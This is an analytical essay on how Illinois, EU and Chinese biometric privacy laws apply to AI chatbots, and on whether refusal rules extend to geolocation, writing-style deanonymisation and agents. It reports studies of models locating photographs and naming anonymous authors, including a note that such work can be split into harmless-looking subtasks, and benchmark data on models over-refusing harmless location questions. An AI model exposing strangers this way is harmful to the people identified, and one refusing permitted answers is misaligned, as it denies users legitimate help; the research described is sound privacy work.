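A company that offers the same chatbot in Chicago and Paris has to comply with the Illinois Act, the GDPR and the AI Act. A Chinese developer with users abroad may have to follow its own country's rules as well. These laws treat faces differently in many ways, but a company can usually obey all of them if it is willing to give something up.

### Stricter laws, different steps and true conflicts

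Sometimes one law is stricter than another, as when the AI Act prohibits something that the GDPR would permit. A company deciding what to build doesn't need to know which law prevails, because it can comply with both by not building the system.

Other differences arise because the laws regulate different steps. The Illinois Act covers the scan of a face, while the AI Act's ban on biometric categorisation covers conclusions about the person. A company may need a written release for the scan and still have to avoid drawing those conclusions. Meeting both duties takes more work, but they do not conflict.

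Two laws truly conflict when obeying one means breaking the other. This requires at least one law that orders a company to do something, but most biometric rules are prohibitions or conditions that a company can satisfy by withdrawing a feature. Lawsuits come closer to creating a conflict. When Texas sued Meta in 2022 over its handling of facial data, the company was planning to delete the face recognition data of more than a billion users. According to The Texas Tribune's *A Ken Paxton lawsuit is why Texans can’t access some face filters* (2022), the state's attorney general asked a court to make Meta preserve relevant data. An order to keep templates that Illinois required Meta to destroy would have created a true conflict if the Illinois Act did not suspend its destruction schedule when a court has issued a valid warrant or subpoena.

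Courts sometimes have to choose between two states' laws even when a company could obey both, which can make the laws appear to conflict. *Meta loss in US biometric privacy case in Ill. underscores facial-filter risks* (Swift, 2026) describes a suit over face filters in Meta's Messenger apps. Meta argued that California's privacy law should apply. That would have ended the case, because the plaintiffs had sued only under the Illinois Act and California lets consumers sue only over data breaches. In February 2026 Judge Nancy Rosenstengel chose Illinois law. Meta could have obeyed both laws by getting written releases from its users.

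### One photograph, five requests

Suppose a man uploads a photograph of a woman he does not know to a chatbot that runs on its developer's servers. He asks five things about her, the last because he is blind. She has not consented, and the company keeps no database of faces. The table gives the likely legal position under each regime, with "Open" marking the main uncertainty.

| Request | Illinois Act | GDPR | AI Act | Chinese law |
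|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is she? | Naming her may add an unlawful disclosure to a claim over the scan. Open: whether the model's vectors are a scan that can identify her. | Unlawful if the model uses her face, unless an Article 9 exception applies. Open: whether recognition without a stored template counts. | No ban, because point (h) covers only live identification for law enforcement. Little doubt. | Probably needs her separate consent. Open: whether the Measures cover chatbots. |
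| Does a second photograph show the same woman? | Any claim concerns the scan. Open: whether matching two unnamed faces identifies anyone. | Probably unlawful without an exception, even if nobody learns her name. Open: as above. | No ban. Little doubt. | Probably needs her separate consent. Open: whether a match without a name establishes her identity. |
| What is her religion? | No rule on the answer. Little doubt. | Probably unlawful without an exception, whether the clue is her face or her headscarf. Open: whether a weak guess reveals a belief. | A single answer is probably lawful, but a system built to sort people by religion is not. Open: how far the provider must prevent such answers. | The Measures probably do not apply, but the privacy law may require her separate consent. Open: whether a guess counts as sensitive information. |
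| Does she look angry? | No rule on the answer. Little doubt. | Lawful with an ordinary legal basis. Open: cases where a mood suggests an illness. | Lawful in private, but generally not if her employer or school asks. Open: what a provider must do when it cannot tell. | No special rule on emotions. Open: whether the portrait itself is sensitive information. |
| Can you describe her? I am blind. | Lawful, because a physical description is not an identifier. A claim over the scan remains possible. | Lawful with an ordinary legal basis. Open: a mention of her headscarf or wheelchair. | Lawful. Open: a description that names her race. | Probably lawful. Open: whether the portrait itself is sensitive information. |
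| Who is liable for a breach? | The company whose servers make the scan. In theory, perhaps the user. | The company, and the user if he publishes the answer. | The provider, and any organisation using the system. Private users are exempt. | The company, because it decides the purpose and method. Private users are exempt. |

The Illinois column changes little from one request to the next, because any unlawful scan has already happened by the time the model answers. Under the other laws, the result depends much more on what the man asks. None of them requires the company to name the woman or guess her religion. A model that declined the first three requests and answered the last would probably comply with the GDPR, the AI Act and Chinese law, but that would do little to protect the company from the Illinois claim.

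Illinois law may be more lenient than EU guidance on whether matching two photographs counts as identification. The EDPB's video guidelines treat recognising a returning shopper as identification, even if the shop never learns her name. Lewis Brisbois' *Illinois Federal Judge Delivers Another Win For BIPA Defendants* reports that the trial judge in the Samsung Gallery case found no identification because the app only grouped unidentified faces, which users could then name themselves. The appeals court upheld the dismissal on a different ground, so the trial judge's reasoning is still open to challenge. It is also a poor guide to the risk, because matching a face to a labelled picture supplies a name.

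The AI Act column relies on the European Commission's guidelines rather than on enforcement decisions. In early 2026, a year after the bans began to apply, the Future of Privacy Forum noted that no authority had announced any enforcement.

### Training in China on faces from Illinois

China exempts algorithm training from its facial recognition Measures, while Illinois requires a written release before a company collects a scan of anyone's face. Illinois is stricter, but a developer could comply with both laws by getting the Illinois releases and training in Hangzhou, because China permits the training without requiring it. In practice, the developer would have to leave out everyone it could not ask for a release, or risk being sued.

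The EU's AI Act has a similar exemption for research and development before a system reaches the market. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the guidelines blur this limit by counting some in-house development as putting a system into service. The GDPR still applies to the personal data used, as China's privacy law probably does. Both places have relaxed their newer, more specialised rules for developers while keeping the general ones.

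Whether the Illinois Act applies depends on where the conduct took place. Perkins Coie's *Amazon and Microsoft Win Summary Judgment in Illinois BIPA Lawsuits* describes two cases about Diversity in Faces, a dataset that IBM researchers built partly from Flickr photographs. Two men who had uploaded pictures to Flickr sued companies that had obtained the dataset. Amazon and Microsoft won in October 2022 because the relevant conduct had not taken place mainly in Illinois. Inside Privacy's *What the Diversity in Faces Litigation Means for Biometric Technologies* reports that every court to decide the question reached the same conclusion.

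A developer that trained in China on pictures from an American website could make the same argument, perhaps more strongly. But it might have to pay for a long lawsuit first. In the Diversity in Faces cases, the courts refused to dismiss on this ground until they saw evidence about where the companies accessed and used the data. The argument is weaker when someone in Illinois uploads a photograph to a chatbot, because that user's conduct takes place in the state.

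Courts may also decide training cases on points that have little to do with AI. In a suit over the use of Facebook and Instagram users' facial data, Meta argues that the plaintiffs cannot show it used their photographs. It also claims the Illinois Act's exemption for financial institutions because it has a financial services subsidiary, according to Law360's *Meta Looks To Toss Facial Data AI Training Claims*. If the court accepted the exemption argument, a competitor without such a subsidiary could still be liable for the same kind of training.

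### Testing for bias needs sensitive data

In EU law, bias testing comes closest to creating a true conflict. Article 10 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for bias and correct any they find. A company selling software that scores recorded job interviews may need to know applicants' ethnic origin to check whether the software gives some groups lower scores, but the GDPR generally forbids processing that information. If neither law had an exception, a provider that could not get everyone's explicit consent would have to breach one of them.

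Legislators dealt with this conflict through the AI Act's exception for bias testing, which the 2026 amendments moved from Article 10 to a new article. The European Parliament and Council tie this exception to the GDPR's own exception for substantial public interests. Under the amended clause on how the two laws fit together, the AI Act still leaves the GDPR unaffected, but now "without prejudice to" the new article, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

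The exception, in *Article 4a* of the EU AI Act, sets six conditions. Three of them, the limits on sharing, keeping and replacing the data, also affect outside auditors. The other three require the company to restrict reuse, control who has access, and record why it could not have used other data. The National Law Review reports that in January 2026 the EU's data protection authorities asked legislators to allow such testing only where strictly necessary. The final text includes the words "strictly necessary".

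Article 4a expressly creates no duty to test systems that are not high-risk. A chatbot developer that wants to know whether its model describes dark-skinned women less accurately than others may use the exception if the bias could, for instance, harm the women's fundamental rights. But a developer that never checks does not breach the article and avoids the burden of handling the data, so the law gives most developers little reason to test.

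The exception has no effect in Illinois. If the interview company tests its software on recordings of people in Chicago, it may need their written releases for any face scans or voiceprints it makes, however useful the test is. It can comply with both laws by recruiting volunteers who agree in writing, but people who agree to have their faces scanned may differ from those who apply for jobs, and it will be hard to recruit enough people from small groups. IBM's researchers created the Diversity in Faces dataset to help make face analysis fairer, and it led to years of litigation over privacy.

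### Accessibility and refusals

Disability laws can require a company to adapt its service, so in principle they could conflict with a refusal to identify people. In the United States, the Americans with Disabilities Act requires many businesses to make reasonable modifications for disabled customers unless the changes would fundamentally alter the service. The European Accessibility Act has applied since June 2025 to listed products and services such as online shops, banking and e-books. Neither law specifies whether a chatbot must tell a blind user who is in a photograph.

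In the example, the company has a good answer to a claim of discrimination. A sighted man would not learn the woman's name by looking at her either, and the description gives the blind man most of what a sighted man would see. The answer is much weaker if the picture shows the blind man's sister, because a sighted man would recognise his own sister at once. If she has consented, the company also cannot say that biometric law required it to refuse, so an accessibility claim would challenge the company's own decision to refuse more than the law required.

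In CSET's translation, Article 5 of the Chinese Measures requires anyone who processes the facial information of disabled or older people to follow national rules on accessible environments. This protects people who have to use a scanner, such as a blind man who cannot line up his face with the camera at an entrance gate, but it would not help him identify the people around him.

An exception for blind users would create its own privacy problem. Under the GDPR, a user's statement that they are blind is health data. If a company demanded proof before letting its model give more information about faces, it would be collecting medical information from people who only wanted a picture described. Giving everyone the same good description makes more sense, because the company then doesn't need to know which users are blind.

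### Companies that refuse to recognise faces but check them

Some laws push companies to collect more information about their users. The UK's Online Safety Act requires services that allow pornography to use highly effective age checks. The regulator, Ofcom, accepts several methods, including credit-card checks, estimating age from a face, and matching a face to an identity document. Australia has barred under-16s from holding accounts on many social media platforms since December 2025. Platforms there must offer users a way to prove their age without a government identity document, which may make face scans more attractive. A selfie can be the easiest way for a company with millions of users to comply, though neither law requires face scans.

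Anthropic now collects facial data for a related purpose. Its updated privacy policy took effect on 8 July 2026, and Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback* quotes it as covering "facial geometry templates", which the policy says some jurisdictions may treat as biometric data. To verify their identity, users photograph a passport or similar document and may also have to take a live selfie, which software compares with the document. An Anthropic spokesperson said the requirement applied to a small subset of users whose accounts the company had flagged but not banned, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says users may also see the request when they try to use certain capabilities, and that the company verifies identity to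 prevent abuse, enforce its policies and comply with legal obligations, though it doesn't name the laws.

Claude still refuses to name people in photographs. A user could verify her identity with a selfie and then find that Claude will not say who is in her own holiday picture. The two policies are compatible because the identity check compares her face with a document she supplied, while the refusal covers everyone whose picture a user might upload. She can also sign a release, unlike a stranger in someone else's photograph, so in this respect the company's practice fits the Illinois Act well.

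The identity check creates legal duties that a refusal cannot remove. A company called Persona collects and holds the documents and selfies, and Anthropic says it does not copy them to its own systems or use them for training. But Anthropic also says it decides how the data are used and how long they are kept, and that it can view records through Persona's platform, for example to review an appeal. An Illinois court could find that this control amounts to possessing biometric data. Anthropic also calls itself the data controller under the GDPR, so it keeps its main responsibilities even though it hired Persona.

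Under the GDPR, consent counts only if people give it freely, and a user who will lose her account if she refuses a face scan has little freedom. Anthropic's help page offers more attempts and a contact form when a check fails, but does not describe an alternative for someone who objects to the selfie. Meta's *How are we using facial recognition technology to confirm your identity?* describes a safer arrangement. Meta compares a video selfie or identity document with a user's profile photographs and deletes the resulting numbers as soon as the comparison ends. People who decline the face check can have staff review their selfie or document, or confirm their identity in another way.

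The identity check may help Anthropic stop people who misuse Claude, but it also gives a contractor, Persona, images of passports and faces that could leak. Discord chose Persona for age checks in February 2026 but reversed the decision after users objected. The Next Web also reports a security incident that left about 2,500 Persona files accessible, though it is unclear how sensitive they were. Persona also provides age checks for ChatGPT and Roblox, according to Biometric Update's *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude*, so a serious breach could affect users of several services.

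### One rule worldwide

The simplest way to handle all these laws is to apply one strict rule everywhere, as Anthropic does when Claude declines to name people. A company that does this does not need to know where its users are and can train and test one version of the model. However, the model then refuses some requests that are lawful where the user lives.

A single rule is also hard to write because no one law is the strictest on everything. The company would follow the GDPR or Chinese law on naming strangers. It would follow the AI Act on inferring emotions, and refuse whenever the user might be an employer or a teacher, which could be in any conversation. It would follow Illinois law on scanning faces, and reject photographs of anyone who had not signed a release. A chatbot that followed all of these rules could not describe an ordinary family photograph unless everyone in it had signed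 one. Companies that say they follow the strictest standard have usually applied it to the model's output and accepted the remaining risk from scanning faces.

### Rules by region

In May 2022, Meta switched off augmented-reality effects in Illinois and Texas, such as those that add hats or dog ears to a live picture of someone's face. Users in the two states saw a message that the effects were "temporarily unavailable" on Facebook, Messenger, Instagram and Portal, according to Axios' *Meta to disable AR filters in Texas, Illinois* (2022). Filters that changed only the lighting or colour stayed on.

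Meta insisted that the effects did not identify anyone and that neither state's law covered them. It said it was switching them off to "prevent meritless and distracting litigation", and planned to bring them back for users who opted in. The Texas attorney general had said his lawsuit could bring penalties of hundreds of billions of dollars. About 20.5 million Texans used Facebook, according to a figure from the lawsuit reported by the Texas Tribune, so many people lost access to a feature that Meta believed was lawful. Fear of a lawsuit can therefore restrict a product well beyond what the law requires.

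The switch-off did not affect claims from earlier years. The Messenger suit was filed in 2023, after the switch-off, and Swift reports that Rosenstengel applied the Illinois Act even though the plaintiffs had sometimes used the apps outside the state. A company that blocks a feature by location can also miss Illinois residents who are travelling or whose connections appear to come from elsewhere.

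Blocking a feature by location works less well for chatbots than it did for Meta's filters. People usually apply filters to themselves, so the user and the person scanned are in the same place. But a chatbot user in Ohio can upload a picture of a woman in Chicago, and the company knows at most where the user is. Blocking photo uploads in Illinois would not protect her, and it would stop people in Chicago from asking about pictures of their gardens.

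OpenAI's *Model Spec* allows regional rules. In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI promises that localisation in its own consumer products will not override anything above guideline level, "except as it relates to legal compliance". The company could therefore make ChatGPT more restrictive in one country to comply with a statute, but not merely to suit local taste. It also promises to be open about significant changes of this kind, especially those that affect fundamental rights. OpenAI encourages customers who build on its models to follow these principles, but does not require them to.

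The exception also covers laws that weaken privacy. If a government required chatbots to identify people photographed at a protest, the clause on localisation would not by itself stop OpenAI from complying, because this too would be legal compliance. Another principle in the same document should prevent it, since OpenAI says that its models should never be used for persecution or mass surveillance. The law would then conflict with the company's own rules, and OpenAI might have to leave the country to resolve the conflict.

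### Consent screens

A consent screen works well for people who upload pictures of themselves. Cesar Padilla, who is suing over the chatbot Grok, had asked it to turn his selfies into images such as a professional headshot, according to MediaPost's *Grok Sued Over Biometric Privacy* (2026). He claims Grok kept his faceprint without written consent. If so, a consent screen before the first upload could have prevented much of the dispute with little effort.

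A consent screen covers only the person who sees it. A meeting host cannot consent for the other participants, just as a user cannot consent for the people in his photographs. Epstein Becker Green's *AI Meeting Assistants and Biometric Privacy* describes a suit against Fireflies.AI, whose software joins online meetings, transcribes them and can tell speakers apart. The plaintiff says that once the host switches it on, the software stores the voiceprints of everyone present, including people who never created an account or agreed to its terms.

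Asking for consent in one product can create evidence against another. Google requires anyone whose voice it clones to record a statement that they own the voice and agree to its use. Loevy & Loevy use this requirement against Google in their complaint about the training of its speech models, much as they use the celebrity licences against Meta. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because a person who wants their voice cloned is already there to be asked, while the speakers in a training archive may be hard to trace. But it could persuade a jury, which unfortunately gives companies a reason not to ask for consent in any product.

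Consent also means little if people cannot refuse. According to the appeals court's opinion on FindLaw, the users who sued Samsung said they could not turn off face recognition in the Gallery app and had to accept it to use the app and the camera. That would be weak consent under the GDPR, and Article 12 of the Chinese Measures forbids coercing people into facial identity checks on the pretext of better service.

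### Processing on the device

Keeping the photograph on the user's phone can help under several of these laws. The Samsung ruling supports this approach in Illinois, the Chinese Measures require it for stored facial information unless the person agrees otherwise, and under the GDPR a company that never receives the data can argue that it does not process it. Storage on the phone is the best option for an assistant that remembers its user's friends, because those friends have usually not given consent.

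The legal protection is less certain than it may appear. Mayer Brown explains that federal courts in Illinois had disagreed on the question, and that in 2021 one of them accepted a claim that Apple possessed the faceprints its Photos app made. On 5 June 2026, two months before the Samsung ruling, Rosenstengel certified three classes of iPhone users in a suit over the same app, according to Bloomberg Law's *Apple iPhone Users Win Class Certification for Biometric Suit* (2026). Swift (2026) reports in *Apple battles over encryption protections for biometrics in US Photos app case* that Apple now relies on encryption, which it says fully protects the data after they leave the phone. If the court agrees, companies could back up face data without being liable for them. If it doesn't, even a feature that copies a photo library to a new phone might remove the protection.

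The largest models do not fit on a phone, so a company that moves its model there would have to give users a smaller one, which may describe pictures less well. The company also can no longer see how people use the model, and cannot easily filter requests or close an abuser's account.

The AI Act would still apply to a model that runs on the user's own device. The Commission's guidelines treat a system as placed on the market whether customers reach it through the cloud or download it, so software built to infer people's religion from their faces would also be unlawful on a phone. On-device processing also does little to protect a woman whose photograph is taken by a man who wants to identify her. Her picture never reaches a company's server, but no one may be monitoring the model he uses, and if he can remove its refusals, he may be able to use it to find out who she is.

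## Do rules drawn from these laws extend to new abilities?

General-purpose models have become good at identifying people from clues other than their faces. A lanyard, the street in the background of a photograph or a paragraph once posted under a false name may be enough. Biometric privacy laws in Illinois, the EU and China deal mainly with faces, fingerprints and voices, and the rules developers drew from them have the same focus.

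A rule can extend to a new ability in three ways. The statute's categories may include the ability, the wording of the developer's rule may include it, or the model may decline requests unlike those in its training. Often only some of these are true. The Illinois Act had listed voiceprints for 16 years when OpenAI released GPT-4o, which can process voices directly, but OpenAI still wrote a separate rule about speakers and trained the model to follow it.

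### Clues around the face

Suppose a user uploads a picture of a runner seen from behind. She is wearing a club jacket and standing under a banner that names the race. A model with web search might be able to work out who she is, even though her face is not visible.

The biometric categories do not cover this. The Illinois Act lists neither clothes nor places, and it expressly excludes descriptions of tattoos. A jacket is not a characteristic of the runner's body or behaviour, so it is not biometric data under the GDPR. Her name is still personal data, so the company needs an ordinary legal basis for processing it. If she were at a protest or a religious service, the answer might also reveal her beliefs, which would bring it under Article 9.

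European law therefore treats naming her by her face as more serious than naming her by her jacket, although the user learns her name either way. She can leave the jacket at home, but her face would let someone recognise her at every race she runs. That justifies stricter rules for databases and tracking, but it matters much less when a stranger wants her name once.

Anthropic's vision guide rules out using Claude to name people in images, whatever the clue, so it covers identifying someone from their surroundings. OpenAI's biometric clauses don't cover this, though its general privacy rule might. A trained refusal can be narrower than the company's written rule. In a small 2026 test, Claude mostly refused to recognise faces but still used the surroundings to arrive at a name.

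### Where a photograph was taken

None of the biometric laws treats a place as a biometric identifier. Under the GDPR, someone's location is ordinary personal data. China's privacy law lists a person's whereabouts as sensitive, but a single old picture may not be enough to count as whereabouts.

California's privacy law comes closest to a rule about precision. It treats "precise geolocation" as sensitive if it places a person within a radius of 1,850 feet (about 564 metres). *Doxing via the Lens* (Luo, Lu and colleagues, 2025) used this distance to measure how much models reveal. But the law's definition covers only data derived from a device, so a developer could argue that it excludes a model's guess based on roof tiles and road signs.

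Luo and colleagues took 500 photographs in six parts of California, including selfies and pictures of private homes, and asked each model where each photograph was taken. Models that reason before answering came within the legal distance for 11.6 per cent of the photographs with one guess and 15 per cent with three. When Claude was excluded because it often gave no usable address, these models came within that distance about twice as often as 268 people without special training in the task. GPT-5 reached 22 per cent with three guesses.

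How accurately models can locate a photo depends heavily on the type of picture. In *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models*, Grainge, Waheed and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models on four sets of images. The best, GPT-4.1, came within a kilometre for 61 per cent of pictures resembling social media posts. For random street views from around the world, it came within 100 kilometres only 11.6 per cent of the time. About 85 per cent of the social media pictures contained text, so part of the skill was probably reading signs. Someone who posts a picture of herself outside a local shop could still be located that way.

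Adding search tools to a model helps further. In the agent described in *GEO-Detective* (2025), these tools cut the share of "unknown" answers by more than half. All these tests used older models, and current ones are probably better.

The models in these studies refuse inconsistently. In the tests by Grainge and colleagues, OpenAI's o4-mini failed to give a usable location 61 per cent of the time, largely because it declined, while GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in the same month, almost always answered. But when other researchers asked o4-mini a plain question about different pictures, it answered readily and often gave more detail than people thought appropriate. Because the tests used different pictures and wording, they do not show why o4-mini behaved so differently. Still, they provide no evidence that a model trained to refuse questions about faces will reliably protect a home address.

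People can also alter a picture before posting it. *GeoCloak* (2026) presents software that edits pictures to mislead models about the location. GPT-5 found the right street for 13.5 per cent of the original pictures and 3.1 per cent of the edited ones, but it still named the right country for 83 per cent of the edited pictures. Adding random noise did not help. The software protects only people who think to use it, and it cannot help a bystander in someone else's picture.

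### Who wrote an anonymous post

Text contains no faces, so it is a good test of how far a biometric rule extends. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) studied 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. They summarised each person's posts, removed names and other direct identifiers, and gave the result to an AI agent with web search. The agent named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and mostly gave no answer for the rest. Each attempt cost $1 to $4.

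Lermen and colleagues also built a system that compares accounts with a large pool of candidates and gives a match only when its confidence score passes a threshold. With the threshold set so that 99 per cent of its matches were right, it linked 45.1 per cent of the Hacker News accounts to the correct LinkedIn profile. An older statistical method linked 0.1 per cent. The researchers note that people who link their accounts publicly are probably easier to identify than people who are trying to hide, so the success rates may be lower for the second group.

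The system relied mainly on what people had written about, such as their work and interests. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) describes an agent that uses writing style instead. It combines a language model's reasoning with stylometry, which measures style through features such as sentence length and common words. Zhang and Zhang report that the agent attributed news articles to their authors with high accuracy, especially when it had a database to consult. They also used its reasoning to guide rewrites that made the authors harder to identify.

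The legal difference between these methods could be large. A person's job and home town are not bodily or behavioural characteristics, so linking accounts by such facts does not involve biometric data. Writing style is arguably a behavioural characteristic, so if a company measures it to identify an author, Article 9 of the GDPR could apply much as it does to a face template.

A developer could reply that the European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act do not treat inferring emotions from written text as biometric. The Illinois Act is clearer because it expressly excludes writing samples from its definition of biometric identifiers. A company could therefore identify anonymous reviewers in Chicago by their writing style without collecting a biometric identifier.

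In April 2026 the journalist Kelsey Piper found that Claude Opus 4.7 could name her as the author of 125 words from an unpublished draft. In The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, she describes getting the same result with a school progress report, a film review and her college application essay. A friend repeated one test on his own computer. Claude's explanations for its guesses were often nonsense, so they would not help a regulator decide whether Claude had used her style or subject matter.

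Piper has published a great deal, and Claude could not identify friends of hers who have not published much. In some cases it named other members of their social circle, which could be worse for the people wrongly named. One reader suggested that Claude might have guessed Piper because she is known for testing AI models this way. But Tom Chivers of Semafor got a similar result with a passage from his own book, according to Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026). His test is weaker evidence because the model may have seen the book, published in 2019, during training.

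Anthropic says Claude refuses to name people in images, but this refusal evidently did not extend to identifying people from their writing. Claude was somewhat reluctant to identify the author of the application essay, apparently because it took her for a student. It may have learned to protect certain groups but not anonymous writers in general. Piper had told it that she was running a test, so her results do not show how it would treat a whistleblower's letter.

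Later versions may be more cautious. Commenters on the LessWrong post *Claude doesn’t know who you are* report that Opus 4.8 sometimes declined to guess or guessed wrongly, but sometimes still named the author. These reports are anecdotal and don't show whether Anthropic trained the model to refuse.

### Smart glasses and agents

Live video from smart glasses shows faces, so biometric categories fit it better than they fit a photo of a street or a paragraph of text. The GDPR might apply to the wearer, because someone who films strangers all day could lose the household exemption, like the homeowner whose security camera filmed the street. OpenAI's clause on live identification would also cover a wearer who used its services to identify people in public.

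A trained refusal may work less well with smart glasses, because the wearer does not have to ask who somebody is. He could say, "Remind me what she told me last time." An assistant with a memory would have to recognise the woman to answer, even if it never said her name. A model trained to refuse "Who is this?" might not refuse this request.

A model can also help identify people without recognising faces itself if it can use a service that does. In 2024 two Harvard students connected Meta's smart glasses to a public face-search site and used a language model to help gather personal details about the people the site found. The site matched the faces, so a model that only refused to recognise faces would not have stopped them.

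Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* covers agents, which are models that carry out tasks by operating websites and other software. It forbids using them with "facial recognition or biometric identification software or websites". This wording covers the Harvard project even though someone else's software matches the faces.

But an agent can still identify the runner without face-search sites, by using a race gallery and a club's website. Another item in the guidance forbids monitoring or tracking people's online activities or movements without notification or consent. This would cover a user who had the agent check the runner's accounts every day, but it is less clear that looking up her name once counts as tracking.

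Read literally, the item on face-search sites also forbids some helpful uses. A woman who suspects a fraudster is using her photo on dating sites might want an agent to search for copies of it. She would be searching for her own face, but the rule makes no exception for consent.

### When a rule blocks harmless answers

The clearest measurements of excessive caution concern location disclosure. Yang, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models Respect Contextual Integrity in Location Disclosure?*, collected 1,200 real photographs and had people judge whether a model should give an exact place, a city or country, or no useful location for each one. "Contextual integrity" is the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's idea that privacy means information flows in ways appropriate to its setting.

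The table gives results for six of the models when the researchers simply asked where a picture was taken.

| Model | Gave too much detail | Gave too little detail |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 47.6% | 7.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.6% | 6.9% |
| o3 | 38.9% | 11.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 34.0% | 22.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 29.5% | 22.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11.5% | 39.2% |

Claude exposed far fewer places that people wanted kept private, but it also withheld many that they considered harmless. Its answers matched human judgement 49.3 per cent of the time, compared with 45.3 per cent for GPT-5, so its caution mostly replaced one kind of error with another. That may still be an improvement, since revealing where someone lives can do more harm than failing to name a tourist attraction.

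Yang and colleagues illustrate the second kind of error with a photograph taken at the replica of the Eiffel Tower in Las Vegas. The sample answer declines to give an exact location because the image "prominently includes a person", even though the person's presence does not make the location of a famous landmark secret. A model that had learned to be careful around faces, without learning why, might well respond like this.

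The five models that the researchers examined more closely became somewhat more cautious when a face was visible, but much less so than the human judges. For pictures with visible faces, three of the models gave too much detail far more often than too little. When no face was visible, the models erred more often by giving too little.

Comparable figures for historical photographs are hard to find, but Anthropic's guide makes no exception for the dead, whom the GDPR does not protect. A well-known picture from the 1927 Solvay Conference shows Albert Einstein, Marie Curie and other physicists, all now dead. If a pupil asks Claude which of them is Curie, Claude should refuse if it follows the guide literally. It might not even need her face to answer, because it could recognise the whole photograph and recall the published caption.

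### Longer lists and broader rules

Companies usually handle a new ability by adding an item to a list. Anthropic says its list of examples for agents is not exhaustive and promises to update it as agents improve. Its usage policy mentions neural data, such as recordings of brain activity, alongside biometric data. OpenAI has added rules to its *Model Spec* for multimodal interactions, autonomous agents and users under 18.

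A list is easy to understand and to turn into tests, but its writers have to foresee a new ability or wait until someone discovers it. Including neural data took foresight, since probably few customers had tried to upload any. Author identification seems to have surprised even heavy users. Piper discovered it when she ran her usual tests on a newly released model.

A developer could instead write a rule about the harm, for example that the model should not help a user expose a stranger. This rule would apply whether the clue was a face, a lanyard, a front door or an anonymous post, and it would still let the pupil ask about Curie. The *Model Spec*'s privacy rule already works somewhat like this, because it covers private information however the model obtained it.

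The model would have to detect that someone is being exposed, which can be difficult. Lermen and colleagues doubt that developers can reliably block the identification of anonymous authors, because the work breaks down into tasks such as summarising, searching and ranking. A request to summarise a forum user's interests may contain no sign that another program will use the summary to find her employer. A usage policy can still forbid the whole project, and the company might notice the pattern across an account's activity.

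A harm rule also would not satisfy the Illinois Act, which imposes duties before anyone is harmed. The developer would still need rules about collecting and storing biometric data.

### Contextual integrity

In Nissenbaum's theory, the same fact can be harmless in one setting and damaging in another, depending on whom it concerns, who passes it on, who receives it, what kind of information it is and the terms on which it is shared. A patient tells her doctor about an illness so that the doctor can treat it. If the doctor tells the patient's employer, the information is the same but the recipient and the terms have changed, and the patient has good reason to object.

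Under the theory, a race organiser would be allowed to match the runner to her finishing time, but a spectator would not be allowed to find out where she lives. Identifying her from her jacket would be much the same as identifying her from her face, because either way the spectator learns something she did not choose to tell him.

A chatbot lacks much of the information this requires, because it sees the picture and the question but usually not the terms on which the runner shared the picture or who is really asking. Yang and colleagues instead have the model judge from the picture what the person who shared it probably intended. Someone who poses in front of a landmark presumably wants people to know where she was, while someone photographed at a protest may not.

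That is a reasonable default, but it doesn't account for who is asking. A human rights investigator might need to know where a protest photograph was taken to establish which police unit fired on the crowd. The same answer could help the police find the protesters. Because the picture is identical in both cases, even a model that understood its setting perfectly could not satisfy both the investigator and the protesters.

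Contextual integrity still needs fixed rules. Yang and colleagues drew on the GDPR, an international human rights treaty and an American law on children's privacy when they wrote instructions for the people judging the pictures. They made refusal the default for several kinds of scene, including political events, illegal acts and children. Two people trained on these instructions agreed closely about a sample of 200 pictures, but partly because of the instructions. Without them, people might have disagreed much more about what a setting warrants.

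### Training on rules and training on reasons

Better wording helps only if the model learns to follow it. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) set out the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants its main models to have. They generally prefer good judgement to strict rules and try to explain the rules they do impose.

Anthropic argues that training a model on a narrow behaviour can change how it understands itself. Suppose Claude learned always to recommend professional help when someone raised an emotional topic, even when this didn't help the person. It might conclude that it is the kind of entity that cares more about "covering myself" than about the person it is talking to. That attitude could then affect its answers on other subjects.

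The face rule could have a similar effect. A model trained to act as if it recognised nobody, including presidents and film stars, might learn that protecting its developer matters more than giving a straight answer. It could instead learn something much more useful, such as respect for strangers' privacy. Most of the refusals in training would fit either lesson, so developers would find out which one the model had learned only when it received a new kind of request.

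Anthropic presents this as its "present understanding", and its example about emotional topics is an illustration, not an experimental result. The company also sees advantages in clear rules, which Askell and colleagues say make sense when mistakes would have severe consequences, when a model's judgement may not be reliable enough, or when flexibility would encourage people to manipulate the model.

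OpenAI gives more weight to explicit rules. It argues that greater intelligence does not determine how a model should balance competing values, and that a model told only to be "helpful and safe" would be making decisions that people should be able to debate. Specific rules also help when the model lacks full information about the user's situation. But OpenAI accepts that rules cannot cover everything. It considers deliberative alignment useful but incomplete. This method trains models to reason about written policies before they answer.

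Experiments on location answers give some evidence of how well written rules work. In *Steering Vision-Language Models for Visual-Contextual Privacy in Location Disclosure*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested four small open models on the pictures from Yang and colleagues' study. They added a written privacy policy to each model's instructions and compared the answers with human judgements. The share of correct answers rose slightly for two models and fell slightly for the other two.

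For Llama 3.2, the policy cut the share of answers with too much detail from 40.7 to 23.9 per cent. But the share with too little rose from 20.6 to 40.7 per cent, so the model gave less detail overall without getting better at telling sensitive pictures from harmless ones. Further training on examples worked much better, raising its accuracy from 38.7 to 60.5 per cent.

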